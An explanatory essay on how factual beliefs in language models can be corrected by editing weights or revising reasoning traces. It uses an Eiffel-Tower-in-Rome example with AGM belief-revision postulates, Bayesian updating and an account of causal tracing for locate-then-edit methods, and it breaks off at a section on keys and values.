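# Revising reasoning traces or editing weights: which gives coherent belief updates in language models

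## What counts as a belief in a language model, and where it can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learned much of what it can state about the world from its training text, and some of that is wrong or outdated. In late May and early June 2025, public broadcasters from 18 countries, mostly European, asked several AI assistants the same news questions. According to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the pope, although he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) found major accuracy issues, including outdated information, in 20% of the answers. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) describes how the privacy campaigner Max Schrems asked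 OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from generating a wrong date of birth for him. According to the legal complaint that followed, OpenAI replied that this was impossible.

Correcting such an error should change the fact and everything that depends on it, and leave the rest as it was. If the pope is Leo XIV, the pope's country of birth changes too, but the author of the 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'* is still Francis. We can try to make such a correction by altering the model itself or by altering the reasoning it writes before it answers.

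### Weights, prompt and reasoning trace

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the network that are set during training. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, developers show the model the start of a passage, let it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it. The network turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of computation, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one.

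To generate text, the software repeatedly picks a likely token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model on the lengthened text. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text the model writes between the question and its final answer. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long trace before answering. Once the words "the tower stands in Rome" are in the trace, the computation of every later token can draw on them. It can also draw directly on the question, so a trace may influence the answer without determining it. Changing a sentence in the trace affects only what comes after it, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The change lasts only for that conversation, because the next one starts from the same weights without the revised trace.

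### Facts and what hangs on them

Research on correcting models usually represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, location, Paris), and a correction replaces the object. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, treat a model's knowledge as a graph of triples. They define the ripple effect of a correction as the set of further triples that the model must add, modify or delete to match the world after the change. Their tests also cover facts that must not change, and the wider use of the term includes both kinds. The severity of a correction is the number of facts it affects. Giving the musician Prince a new sibling affects few facts, while moving Rome from Italy to France affects many, including the country of the Colosseum and the language that people speak in the city.

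Evaluators use the graph to keep track of a model's beliefs, and the model does not contain it as a file. To establish that a model holds a triple, researchers check whether it gives the right object for several differently worded queries.

Some consequences of a fact follow only when it is combined with other facts. A multi-hop question is one whose answer needs two or more facts in a chain. For example, "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" can be answered by combining the facts that the tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France. Paris is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two hops. If the tower moves to Rome, the bridge entity becomes Rome and the answer should become Italy. The corrected fact can also come at the end of the chain, as in "In which city is the tower that bears Gustave Eiffel's name?", where the tower is the bridge entity. However, training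 text often states that the Eiffel Tower is in France, so a model may give that answer without combining any facts, and changing the tower's city may not change it.

### Answers, probabilities and activations

For correcting a model's beliefs, a workable definition of a belief is a claim the model relies on across varied questions, not just in one fixed prompt. Researchers look for beliefs in the model's answers, the probabilities it assigns, and its internal activations.

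A model's answers are the easiest evidence of belief to collect, but a single answer is weak evidence because rewording the question can change it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether many answers are consistent with each other. They took 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model sixteen prompts per case, three asking how probable something was and the rest asking for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds. From some of the responses they inferred a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for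 guessing. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Belief measured this way does predict the behaviour of strong models, but the result bears less directly on correction. All sixteen prompts for a case depend on one unknown, so a model could pass this test and still fail to combine two facts, such as the tower's city and the city's country.

Probabilities add a measure of strength. One can simply ask for a number, and for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's experiments that one report carried over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses together. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to read the strength off the next-token probabilities instead. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every way of assenting ("yes", "yeah", "I couldn't agree more") to get as(p). Do the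 same for every way of dissenting to get ds(p). The credence, or strength of belief, is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the combined probability of assent and dissent excludes the probability that goes to evasions. Suppose that when asked whether the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model gives 6% to assent, 54% to dissent and 40% to evasions. Its credence that the tower is in Rome is 0.06 / 0.60, or 0.1. Hofweber and colleagues leave out phrases like "I am quite sure that p" because whether a model's expressed certainty matches its credence is a separate question. They also limit the measure to revealed belief. The measure would fail on a model that had learned to answer contrary to its beliefs.

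That limit is one reason to look at activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text. Researchers train a probe, a separate classifier, to tell true statements from false ones using only the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for whatever a probe picks up to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on settled facts, coherent across reworded and logically related sentences, uniform across subject matter, and used by the model to produce its output. These requirements are hard to meet. Probes that scored above 80% on common facts fell to between 40 and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to the test.

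A model can also assert a claim that its activations do not represent as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures and then probed them on false claims the figure would have accepted, such as the view of Darwin's contemporaries that an aether transmits light. A prompt made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the character's identity every time, but the probes detected little change in what the model represented as true. Fine-tuning on in-character answers moved the false claims only 0.05 of the distance from the average false statement to the average true one. For comparison, the team trained a model into emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour causes broad misbehaviour. In that model, falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 0.28 of that distance. When challenged, it stood by false claims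 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model fine-tuned on in-character answers.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track something close to belief, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in text. Asking a model for an impersonation also differs from telling it a new fact. Even so, one correct answer is weak evidence that a correction has taken hold. For this reason, Slocum and colleagues also challenge the model and test its downstream reasoning in their work on belief depth.

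### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Calling a corrected model inconsistent assumes that it should be consistent, and Hofweber and colleagues ask whether it should. Coherence norms require, for example, that one not believe both a claim and its negation, and that one's credences in the two sum to 1. A person who violates these norms of rationality is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because the norms don't apply to it.

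Their argument starts from the claim that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining, falsely, that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. In a model that has only gone through pre-training, the initial phase in which it learns to predict text, the function of internal states is to improve those predictions. A false representation that improves them fulfills its function. Truth is therefore not the standard for judging such representations, so they are not beliefs, even if the model has built up a detailed picture of the world. There is also no reason to require such a model to be coherent, since the text it has to reproduce contradicts itself.

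When human raters reward truthful answers in later training, truth becomes part of the purpose of the states behind those answers. Perception through a camera, or training on text that developers select for its truth, might have the same effect. The states should then be logically coherent. They should also be probabilistically coherent, because the philosopher James Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Its squared distance from the truth is 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 reduce those distances to 0.405 and 0.605.

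The step from reward to truth is the weakest part of the argument. Raters reward what they take to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues concede. They also reward helpfulness and concision. A contradiction in a model's answers might therefore be a lapse of rationality or a success at modelling contradictory text, and with present models it is hard to tell which. Users still have a simpler reason to want coherence, since they can't plan a trip to a tower if one answer places it in Rome and the next places it in France.

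Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms for changing beliefs over time, such as updating on evidence, do not yet apply to language models, because editing a model is an outside intervention and current models have nothing that counts as evidence. This is less convincing for a reasoning model that reads a news report in its prompt and works through what follows from it. They also conclude that a model's present beliefs ought to cohere with one another, however it came by them. The same test of coherence can therefore apply to a change in the weights and a change in the trace.

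Current models meet the standard to very different degrees. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, elicited forecasts about events in stock-return data and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against them. Coherent forecasts allow no such profit. They found substantial incoherence, and more of it where the events had richer logical relations, so a correction to one belief may not spread to related ones. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the incoherence tenfold. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against the law of total probability, by which the probability of an event is the weighted average of its probabilities in each possible case. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models, and persistent incoherence was unrelated to the length of the reasoning.

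### One set of weights, many speakers

This section has so far treated the model as a single believer, but it can also be seen as a simulator of many. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions who never settles on an object. Each answer narrows the set of objects that would still fit, and a dialogue narrows the set of characters the model might be playing in the same way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on this picture in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users mostly interact. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as we do to a character in a story, but are more doubtful about attributing them to the network. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it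 is roughly right, a correction about the Eiffel Tower should change the Assistant's answers without changing every story the model writes about Paris.

Beliefs can vary between runs of the same model on the same question. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate reasoning passages about a case, then sampled repeated probability estimates after each one. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which passage preceded them. What a model believes when it answers comes partly from its weights and partly from the text it has just written. These cases were uncertain, though, and estimates for a settled fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, would presumably vary far less.

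A belief can be corrected in the model's weights, in the prompt or in the reasoning trace. A weight edit aimed at one fact, or further training, changes the parameters, and every later conversation starts from the altered model. An in-context edit states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. A trace revision changes the model's reasoning while it is working towards an answer, so that the reasoning agrees with the new fact.

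### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Take a model that holds four beliefs:

- The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
- Paris is in France.
- Rome is in Italy.
- The tower was built for the 1889 exposition in Paris.

Someone then tells the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. This false claim is convenient for testing because ordinary training text puts the tower in Paris, so an answer of "Rome" almost certainly comes from what the model was told.

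| Expected effect | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | In which city is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Rome |
| Change | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | France | Italy |
| Change | What is the official language of the country where the tower stands? | French | Italian |
| Change | Can a tourist in Paris visit the tower without leaving France? | Yes | No |
| No change | In which country is Paris? | France | France |
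| No change | In which country is Rome? | Italy | Italy |
| No change | In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris |
| No change | Which city hosted the 1889 exposition? | Paris | Paris |
| No change | Which currency does the tower's ticket office take? | Euro | Euro |
| Unclear | For which event did builders put up the tower? | The 1889 exposition | The same, or unknown |
| Unclear | In which city did builders first put up the tower? | Paris | Paris or Rome |
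| Unclear | Has anyone moved the tower? | No | Yes or no |
| Unclear | Is the tower a symbol of France? | Yes | Yes or no |

The correction changes the bridge entity in the currency question from France to Italy, but the answer is still the euro. A model that ignored the correction would therefore still answer correctly, and evaluators could mistake this for a belief update.

The unclear cases involve the belief about the exposition. The new claim is about where the tower is now, so it does not contradict a belief about 1889. Someone may have moved the tower after the exposition closed, which would keep the belief about 1889 true but requires assuming a move that nobody mentioned. Or the tower may always have stood in Rome, in which case the old account of its construction is false. Both readings fit the instruction, so a fair test should accept either. It can still require a model's answers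 to be consistent with each other. A model that answers that the tower has always stood in Rome should not go on to describe workers building it beside the Seine.

Even the rows marked "change" depend on more than logic. The new claim conflicts with "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" only if the tower stands in one city at a time. A model could also keep "the Eiffel Tower is in France" by concluding that Rome is in France, which is consistent but absurd, and would put the Colosseum in France too. Ruling out such repairs requires a principle about how much a believer should give up. The usual starting point is the AGM postulates, the conditions on rational belief change that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out in 1985.

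## The postulates of rational belief revision as tests for a model

AGM theory represents what someone believes as a belief set, which is a set of sentences K that contains all of its own logical consequences. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of a set of sentences A. If someone believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that everything in Paris is in France, their belief set also contains "the Eiffel Tower is in France", even if they have never thought about it.

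A believer can change K in three ways. Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p without adding its negation. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes as much as consistency requires.

### The eight postulates for revision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic postulates for revision and two supplementary ones. In their notation, ¬p is the negation of p, ∈ means "is in", ⊆ means "is a subset of", and Cn(∅) is the set of logical truths.

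| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The revised set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The believer accepts the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The revised set contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new sentence fits with the old beliefs, the believer adds it and gives nothing up. |
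| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is consistent | Unless the new sentence contradicts itself, the revised set contains no contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If (p ↔ q) ∈ Cn(∅), then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p & q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together yields nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ Cn(K ∗ p), then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p & q) | If q fits with the result of revising by p, learning both together yields everything the two steps yield. |

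The last two postulates concern learning two things together. Suppose someone learns that the tower is in Rome and that its lifts are out of order. If the claim about the lifts is consistent with what they believe after accepting the claim about Rome, they should end up with the same beliefs whether they learn both at once or one after the other.

Inclusion and Vacuity protect unrelated beliefs only when the new sentence p is consistent with the belief set K. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* calls this a mild revision, and calls a revision severe when K contains ¬p. Every correction of a false belief is severe. In a severe revision, Vacuity does not apply, and Inclusion holds whatever the believer does, because K + p contains a contradiction and therefore, in classical logic, every sentence.

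A believer could therefore respond to the news about the tower by forgetting everything else. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes such a rule, called full-meet revision. When p conflicts with K, the result is Cn(p), which contains only p and its consequences. The rule satisfies all eight postulates, and the philosopher Hans Rott calls it amnesic. A model that followed it would place the tower in Rome but lose the information about where the Louvre is.

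Parikh proposed a further condition in 1999 to rule this out. It splits the belief set into parts that share no vocabulary and allows changes only to the parts that share vocabulary with the new sentence. The condition is compatible with the AGM postulates but does not follow from them. Evaluators who expect a correction about the tower to leave beliefs about the Louvre unchanged are relying on something like Parikh's condition.

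### Choosing what to give up

The standard way to construct a revision is the Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept that the tower is in Rome, the believer first stops believing that it isn't, then adds the belief that it is. All the difficult choices come in the first step, which is called contraction.

Contraction has six basic postulates, and five are close counterparts of those for revision. The contracted set contains all its logical consequences, and it does not contain p unless p is a logical truth. Contraction adds nothing to K, changes nothing if p was not in K, and gives the same result for logically equivalent sentences. The sixth postulate is Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. It requires the believer to give up so little that adding p back restores every original belief.

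Recovery gives the right result when someone loses and then regains the belief that there is a dollar in their pocket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a case against it. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any child. A reliable source then confirms that she had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe in both the son and the daughter again, although only the novel supported those beliefs. Finding a good contraction for belief sets without Recovery remains an open problem. Under the most plausible operation without it, severe withdrawal, if a scholar can give up "my car is in front of the house" and keep "Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*", then giving up the Shakespeare belief means giving up the car belief too.

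Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, meaning their value in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature generally outrank single observations because they explain more. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, since nobody can give up q and consistently keep p. In contraction, a belief q survives the removal of p exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. This rule does not apply when p is a logical truth, which cannot be removed.

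In the tower example, let p be "the tower is not in Rome" and q be "builders put it up in Paris". Then "p or q" is equivalent to "if the tower is in Rome, builders still put it up in Paris". The believer keeps q if they hold this conditional more firmly than p. Contractions that follow an entrenchment ranking are exactly those that satisfy the six basic postulates and two supplementary ones about conjunctions.

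### Finite bases and derived beliefs

A belief set is infinite and contains no record of which beliefs support which others. A belief base is a finite list of explicitly held claims, from which the other beliefs follow. The believer revises only the list, and a derived belief is dropped once the list no longer implies it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two observers of a vote on steel subsidies. Abe separately believes that the Liberal Party will support the proposal and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms. Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their belief sets are identical, but when both learn that the party will oppose the proposal, Abe still expects Ms. Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

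A language model that has memorized "the Eiffel Tower is in France" holds the belief the way Abe does, and one that works out the country from the city holds it the way Bob does.

Bases also avoid the trouble with Recovery. If a base contains the claims "someone tossed the coin" and "someone tossed the coin and it landed heads", removing the first means removing the second too, because the second implies the first. Adding the first back does not restore the second. The theory for bases replaces Recovery with a postulate called Relevance, under which a believer may drop a claim from the base only if that claim helps to imply the sentence being removed.

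A model that writes out its reasoning is closer to a base than to a belief set. Its trace contains finitely many sentences, some recalled or taken from the prompt and others derived from these. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that agents with limited resources cannot use the AGM model without modification, since belief sets are usually infinite. But the comparison with bases fails in one respect. If someone changes "the tower is in Paris" to "the tower is in Rome" in a trace, the later sentence "so it is in France" remains, and the model can still use it. Truth maintenance systems, which *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes as tracking the justifications of beliefs, address this problem.

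A base can also be revised in two orders. Internal revision removes ¬p and then adds p. External revision adds p and then removes ¬p, so the base is contradictory between the two steps. An in-context edit resembles the first step of external revision, because the new fact is in the prompt while the old one remains in the weights, and the old one may never be removed.

### Computing the revised base

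Take the four beliefs about the tower, and make explicit the assumption that it has stayed where it was:

- P: The tower is in Paris.
- F: Paris is in France.
- I: Rome is in Italy.
- E: Builders put up the tower in Paris for the 1889 exposition.
- N: Nobody has moved the tower.

Three rules stay fixed: the tower is in one city at a time, a building nobody has moved is in the city where it was built, and anything in a city is in that city's country.

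Under the Levi identity, revising the base by R, "the tower is in Rome", requires first removing ¬R. Given the rules, P implies ¬R by itself, and E and N imply it together. So P must be removed, along with at least one of E and N. The largest parts of the base that do not imply ¬R are {F, I, E} and {F, I, N}.

If E is more entrenched than N, the believer keeps E, gives up N and adds R, which gives {F, I, E, R}. If N is more entrenched, the result is {F, I, N, R}. If they are equally entrenched, the believer keeps only what {F, I, E} and {F, I, N} have in common and adds R, which gives {F, I, R}.

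| Question | E above N | N above E | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which city is the tower? | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| In which country is the tower? | Italy | Italy | Italy |
| In which country is Paris? | France | France | France |
| In which city did builders put it up? | Paris | Rome | Unknown |
| Has anyone moved it? | Yes | No | Unknown |

All three results contain R and are consistent, so they meet Success and Consistency. They also meet Closure once we take all the logical consequences of each base. Inclusion and Vacuity hold trivially because R contradicts the original beliefs.

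Aravanis cites a theorem by Katsuno and Mendelzon that a revision rule satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it corresponds to a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility, with the worlds that fit K ranked as most plausible. To revise by p, the believer takes the most plausible worlds in which p is true and believes whatever holds in all of them. Ranking E above N corresponds to thinking it more plausible that the tower was moved from Paris to Rome than that it was always in Rome, and ranking N above E corresponds to the reverse. Both rankings are legitimate, so both revisions are rational by AGM standards, even though they give opposite answers about whether anyone moved the tower.

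The postulates leave this choice open, and Almeida and Casals note that AGM theory offers little guidance on where the preferences should come from. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) includes such undetermined consequences among twelve open problems for the field.

Evaluators therefore need to grade the open questions together. A model can acceptably answer "Paris" when asked where the tower was built, or "no" when asked whether it has been moved, but giving both answers contradicts R.

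### A wrong belief or a changed world

The two entrenchment orders fit two kinds of new information. A believer may learn that they were wrong or that the world has changed. Max Schrems's date of birth doesn't change, so a model that gives another date has been wrong all along. Francis was pope until 2025, so a model that still names him as pope needs a new fact about the present but should keep its beliefs about the past.

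Katsuno and Mendelzon use the word "update" only for learning that the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* explains that revision is about which beliefs to discard, while update is about which change in the world led to the new observation. If a database places Table 7 in Office 1 and someone enters that it is in Office 2, the natural conclusion under update is that somebody moved the table.

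Katsuno and Mendelzon's eight postulates for update mostly parallel those for revision. The main difference is that a believer who is unsure which of several situations holds must update each one separately and then pool the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If they learn that the book was there all along, they discard the magazine situation and conclude that there is no magazine. If they learn that someone has just put a book on the table, they add a book to each situation. The magazine is still there in one of them, so they can't rule it out.

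In the tower example, update gives {F, I, E, R}, but learning that the tower has always been in Rome calls for revision and puts E in doubt.

Friedman and Halpern argue that revision can be used for changing worlds as well as static ones, provided the truth of each claim stays fixed. Dating a claim fixes its truth, so "the tower was in Paris in 1889" stays true even if the tower later moves. They show that if every claim carries a date, Katsuno and Mendelzon's update, which is usually associated with changing worlds, comes very close to AGM revision. The remaining difference is mostly in prior assumptions. Under update, histories are more plausible when abnormal events happen as late as possible, so a surprising observation is put down to a recent change.

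This matters in practice because a correction in the form (Eiffel Tower, location, Rome) has no date. Hase and colleagues make a related complaint that editing methods receive inputs such as "The Space Needle is in London" without a source or any surrounding conversation. Someone who writes the correction into a prompt or a trace can easily add "since last year". Someone who edits a single triple into the weights can't, although a longer training document could include the date.

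### Repeated revision

The eight postulates cover one change at a time. In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl proposed four more for a revision by p followed by a revision by q:

- **DP1:** If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Learning that the tower is in Italy and then that it is in Rome should have the same result as learning only that it is in Rome.
- **DP2:** If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Learning "Rome" and then "Milan" should have the same result as learning only "Milan".
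- **DP3:** If K ∗ q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q implies p. Suppose that someone who learned of the tower's location in Rome would still believe that builders put it up in Paris. Hearing beforehand that builders put it up in Paris should not make them drop that belief.
- **DP4:** If K ∗ q does not imply ¬p, then neither does (K ∗ p) ∗ q. If q alone would leave p open, learning p first should not lead the believer to reject it after q.

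Learning p may move the possible worlds where p is true, as a group, relative to those where p is false, but it must not reorder the worlds within either group.

DP2 gives a strict test for undoing a correction. Suppose someone who believes the tower is in Paris learns that it is in Rome, and then that it is in Paris after all. Being in Paris rules out being in Rome, so DP2 requires the final beliefs to equal K ∗ P. K already contained P, so K ∗ P equals K by Vacuity. The reversal should therefore restore all the original beliefs, including any about 1889 that the correction changed. Amnesic revision fails this test because it leaves the believer with only "the tower is in Rome" and its consequences after the first step, and only "the tower is in Paris" and its consequences after the second.

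DP1 to DP4 do not always require a model to keep an earlier correction after it receives another. Suppose a model learns that the tower is in Rome and then that the Louvre is in Madrid. The claim about the Louvre neither implies nor excludes the claim about the tower, so DP1 and DP2 do not apply. If the model had learned only about the Louvre, it would still have placed the tower in Paris, so the conditions of DP3 and DP4 are not met either. A model that put the tower back in Paris after the second correction would therefore violate none of the four postulates. Ruling this out requires something like Parikh's condition, as it does for a single edit.

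### From postulates to measurements

Most of the postulates have a rough counterpart among the tests researchers use on corrected models, and *AGM-Bench* turns several postulates directly into tests for language models. In the table, reliability is the share of corrected facts the model gives when asked directly. Locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same, and portability is the share of questions about a corrected fact's consequences that the model answers correctly.

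| Postulate | Measurement | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Reliability | A model can give the new answer to one prompt without relying on it elsewhere. |
| Extensionality | Same answer to paraphrased questions | The postulate is about different wordings of the correction, not of the question. |
| Inclusion and Vacuity | Locality | Neither protects unrelated beliefs when the new fact conflicts with an old one. |
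| Closure | Portability | Testers can only sample the consequences, and the model may lack another fact it needs. |
| Consistency | Rate of contradictory answers | One contradiction violates the postulate, but a rate treats it as a small fault. |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | Same answers after one combined correction and after two in turn | The two results need to match only if the second fact fits with the result of the first correction. |
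| Darwiche-Pearl | Sequential edits | The postulates do not require an earlier correction to survive a later, unrelated one. |

A failure of Closure is easy to mistake for a failure of Extensionality. Suppose a corrected model answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is, and "Paris" when asked which city has the tower. It has failed Closure, because it holds a claim but lacks an equivalent one. To test Extensionality, researchers would need to make the same correction in two wordings, on two copies of the model, and compare all the answers that follow. Everyday paraphrases are also seldom strictly equivalent.

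In a test of Closure, a wrong answer to a multi-hop question counts against a correction only if the model holds the other facts in the chain. If a model still answers that the tower is in France after a correction places it in Rome, the tester should check that the model places Rome in Italy. A right answer can also mislead if it would be the same without the correction, as when the question is which currency the tower's ticket office takes, since both countries use the euro.

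The consistency postulate is difficult to apply literally. In classical logic, a single contradiction commits a believer to every sentence, but no model that contradicts itself about the tower then asserts everything. Belief bases are again the better fit because they allow for different contradictory states, some of which contain far more errors than others.

The success postulate needs particular care when the correction is in the trace. Adding "the tower is in Rome" there presents the claim to the model, but only what the model writes afterwards can show whether it accepts the claim.

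### Objections and the Bayesian standard

Closure can seem an absurd demand, because nobody draws all the consequences of their beliefs. Levi answers that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually believe. On this view, a model that places the tower in Rome and also in France has failed to live up to a commitment, as a person can. Other theorists have built models of belief change for reasoners with limited capacities, often using finite bases, but finite bases alone do not make revision computationally easy. Almeida and Casals report that AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

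Hase and colleagues add that complete coherence may not be worth the computation it requires, because an agent that worked out every consequence of each observation would never do anything else. They recommend controlling for the amount of computation when comparing editing methods. The same control would help in comparing weight edits with trace revisions, since a weight edit takes computation once, whereas a trace takes it on every question.

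Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates because it requires the believer to accept any input, however implausible. Theories of non-prioritized revision drop this requirement. In credibility-limited revision, the believer revises by credible sentences and ignores the rest. Screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that conflicts with it. Selective revision lets the believer accept part of an input. For example, someone who hears that the tower is in Rome and has always been there might accept only that it is there now. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) is a recent example of work on these theories.

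Whether the Success postulate is the right test depends on who is making the correction. A developer who corrects a known error wants the model to accept the correction, but a chatbot that accepted every user's claim about the Eiffel Tower would be an unreliable source of facts. Hase and colleagues point out that evaluations of model editing do not distinguish the two situations, although the situations call for opposite behaviour.

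A further limitation is that AGM theory deals only in full belief, while models hold claims with varying confidence. For degrees of belief the usual standard is Bayesian. On learning s, the believer replaces the probability of every claim x with

Pr′(x) = Pr(s & x) / Pr(s)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.001 to the tower being in Rome, with 0.0008 for a move from Paris and 0.0002 for its always having been there. Conditioning on the tower being in Rome raises these to 0.8 and 0.2. AGM theory would need an entrenchment order to choose between the two histories, whereas the Bayesian keeps both and weights them. Conditioning is undefined when the learned statement s has probability zero. It also makes s certain, so the believer can never later learn that s was false, which rules out the reversal that DP2 describes.

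Full belief also differs from high probability. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) gives a counterexample with four equally likely possibilities and a threshold for belief of 0.75. For example, if the tower is equally likely to be in Paris, Rome, Milan or Madrid, the claim that it is not in Paris has a probability of 0.75 and so counts as a belief, as do the same claims about the other three cities. Together these beliefs rule out all four cities, even though the tower must be in one of them. A model with coherent probabilities can therefore appear to violate Closure and Consistency when an evaluator converts its probabilities into yes-or-no beliefs.

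Hase and colleagues built a test that avoids this conversion. They trained a small language model from scratch on 204 million tokens of text about a partly invented world, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. For a basic fact such as where someone studied, the Bayesian model counts how often each answer appears in the text and adds one to every count. If there are three possible schools, and the first appears nine times and the others never, the first has a probability of 10/12. A correction in favour of the second school is treated as extra observations of it. With 208 of them, the second school's probability reaches 209/220, or 0.95, which is the lower of the two levels of evidence the team used. The higher level is a fixed 1,000 observations. No correction is completely certain, so later evidence can still overturn it.

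The correction should then carry over to facts that depend on it. If 60% of people from the second school become architects and 2% of people from the other schools do, the probability that this person is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.57. The researchers compare the language model's probability with such targets. They also test logical coherence, for instance whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation add to 1. Their model violated such rules before they had edited anything, so a fair test of a correction has to measure coherence before and after it.

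The Bayesian standard depends on the believer's prior beliefs, so two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues know the right answers in their experiment because they control all the text that the model learned from. Nobody has such a benchmark for a commercial model, so an evaluator who sees a surprising answer after a correction must first find out what else the model believes.

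## How a weight edit works and why it stays local

Most methods for editing a single fact into a model's weights use an approach called locate-then-edit. They find the weights that matter most when the model recalls the fact, then calculate a change to those weights so that the model recalls a different one. The three best-known versions, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, date from 2022 to 2024. Their inventors tested them on models that are small and weak by current standards, but researchers still use them as baselines for newer methods.

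### Finding the layer that carries a fact

Each layer of a language model adds to every token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the token. The layer's attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part works on each token separately.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find which parts of GPT-2 XL recall facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, with nothing changed, it predicted "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from predicting the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered.

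Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of a feed-forward layer recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. Attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

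### Keys and values

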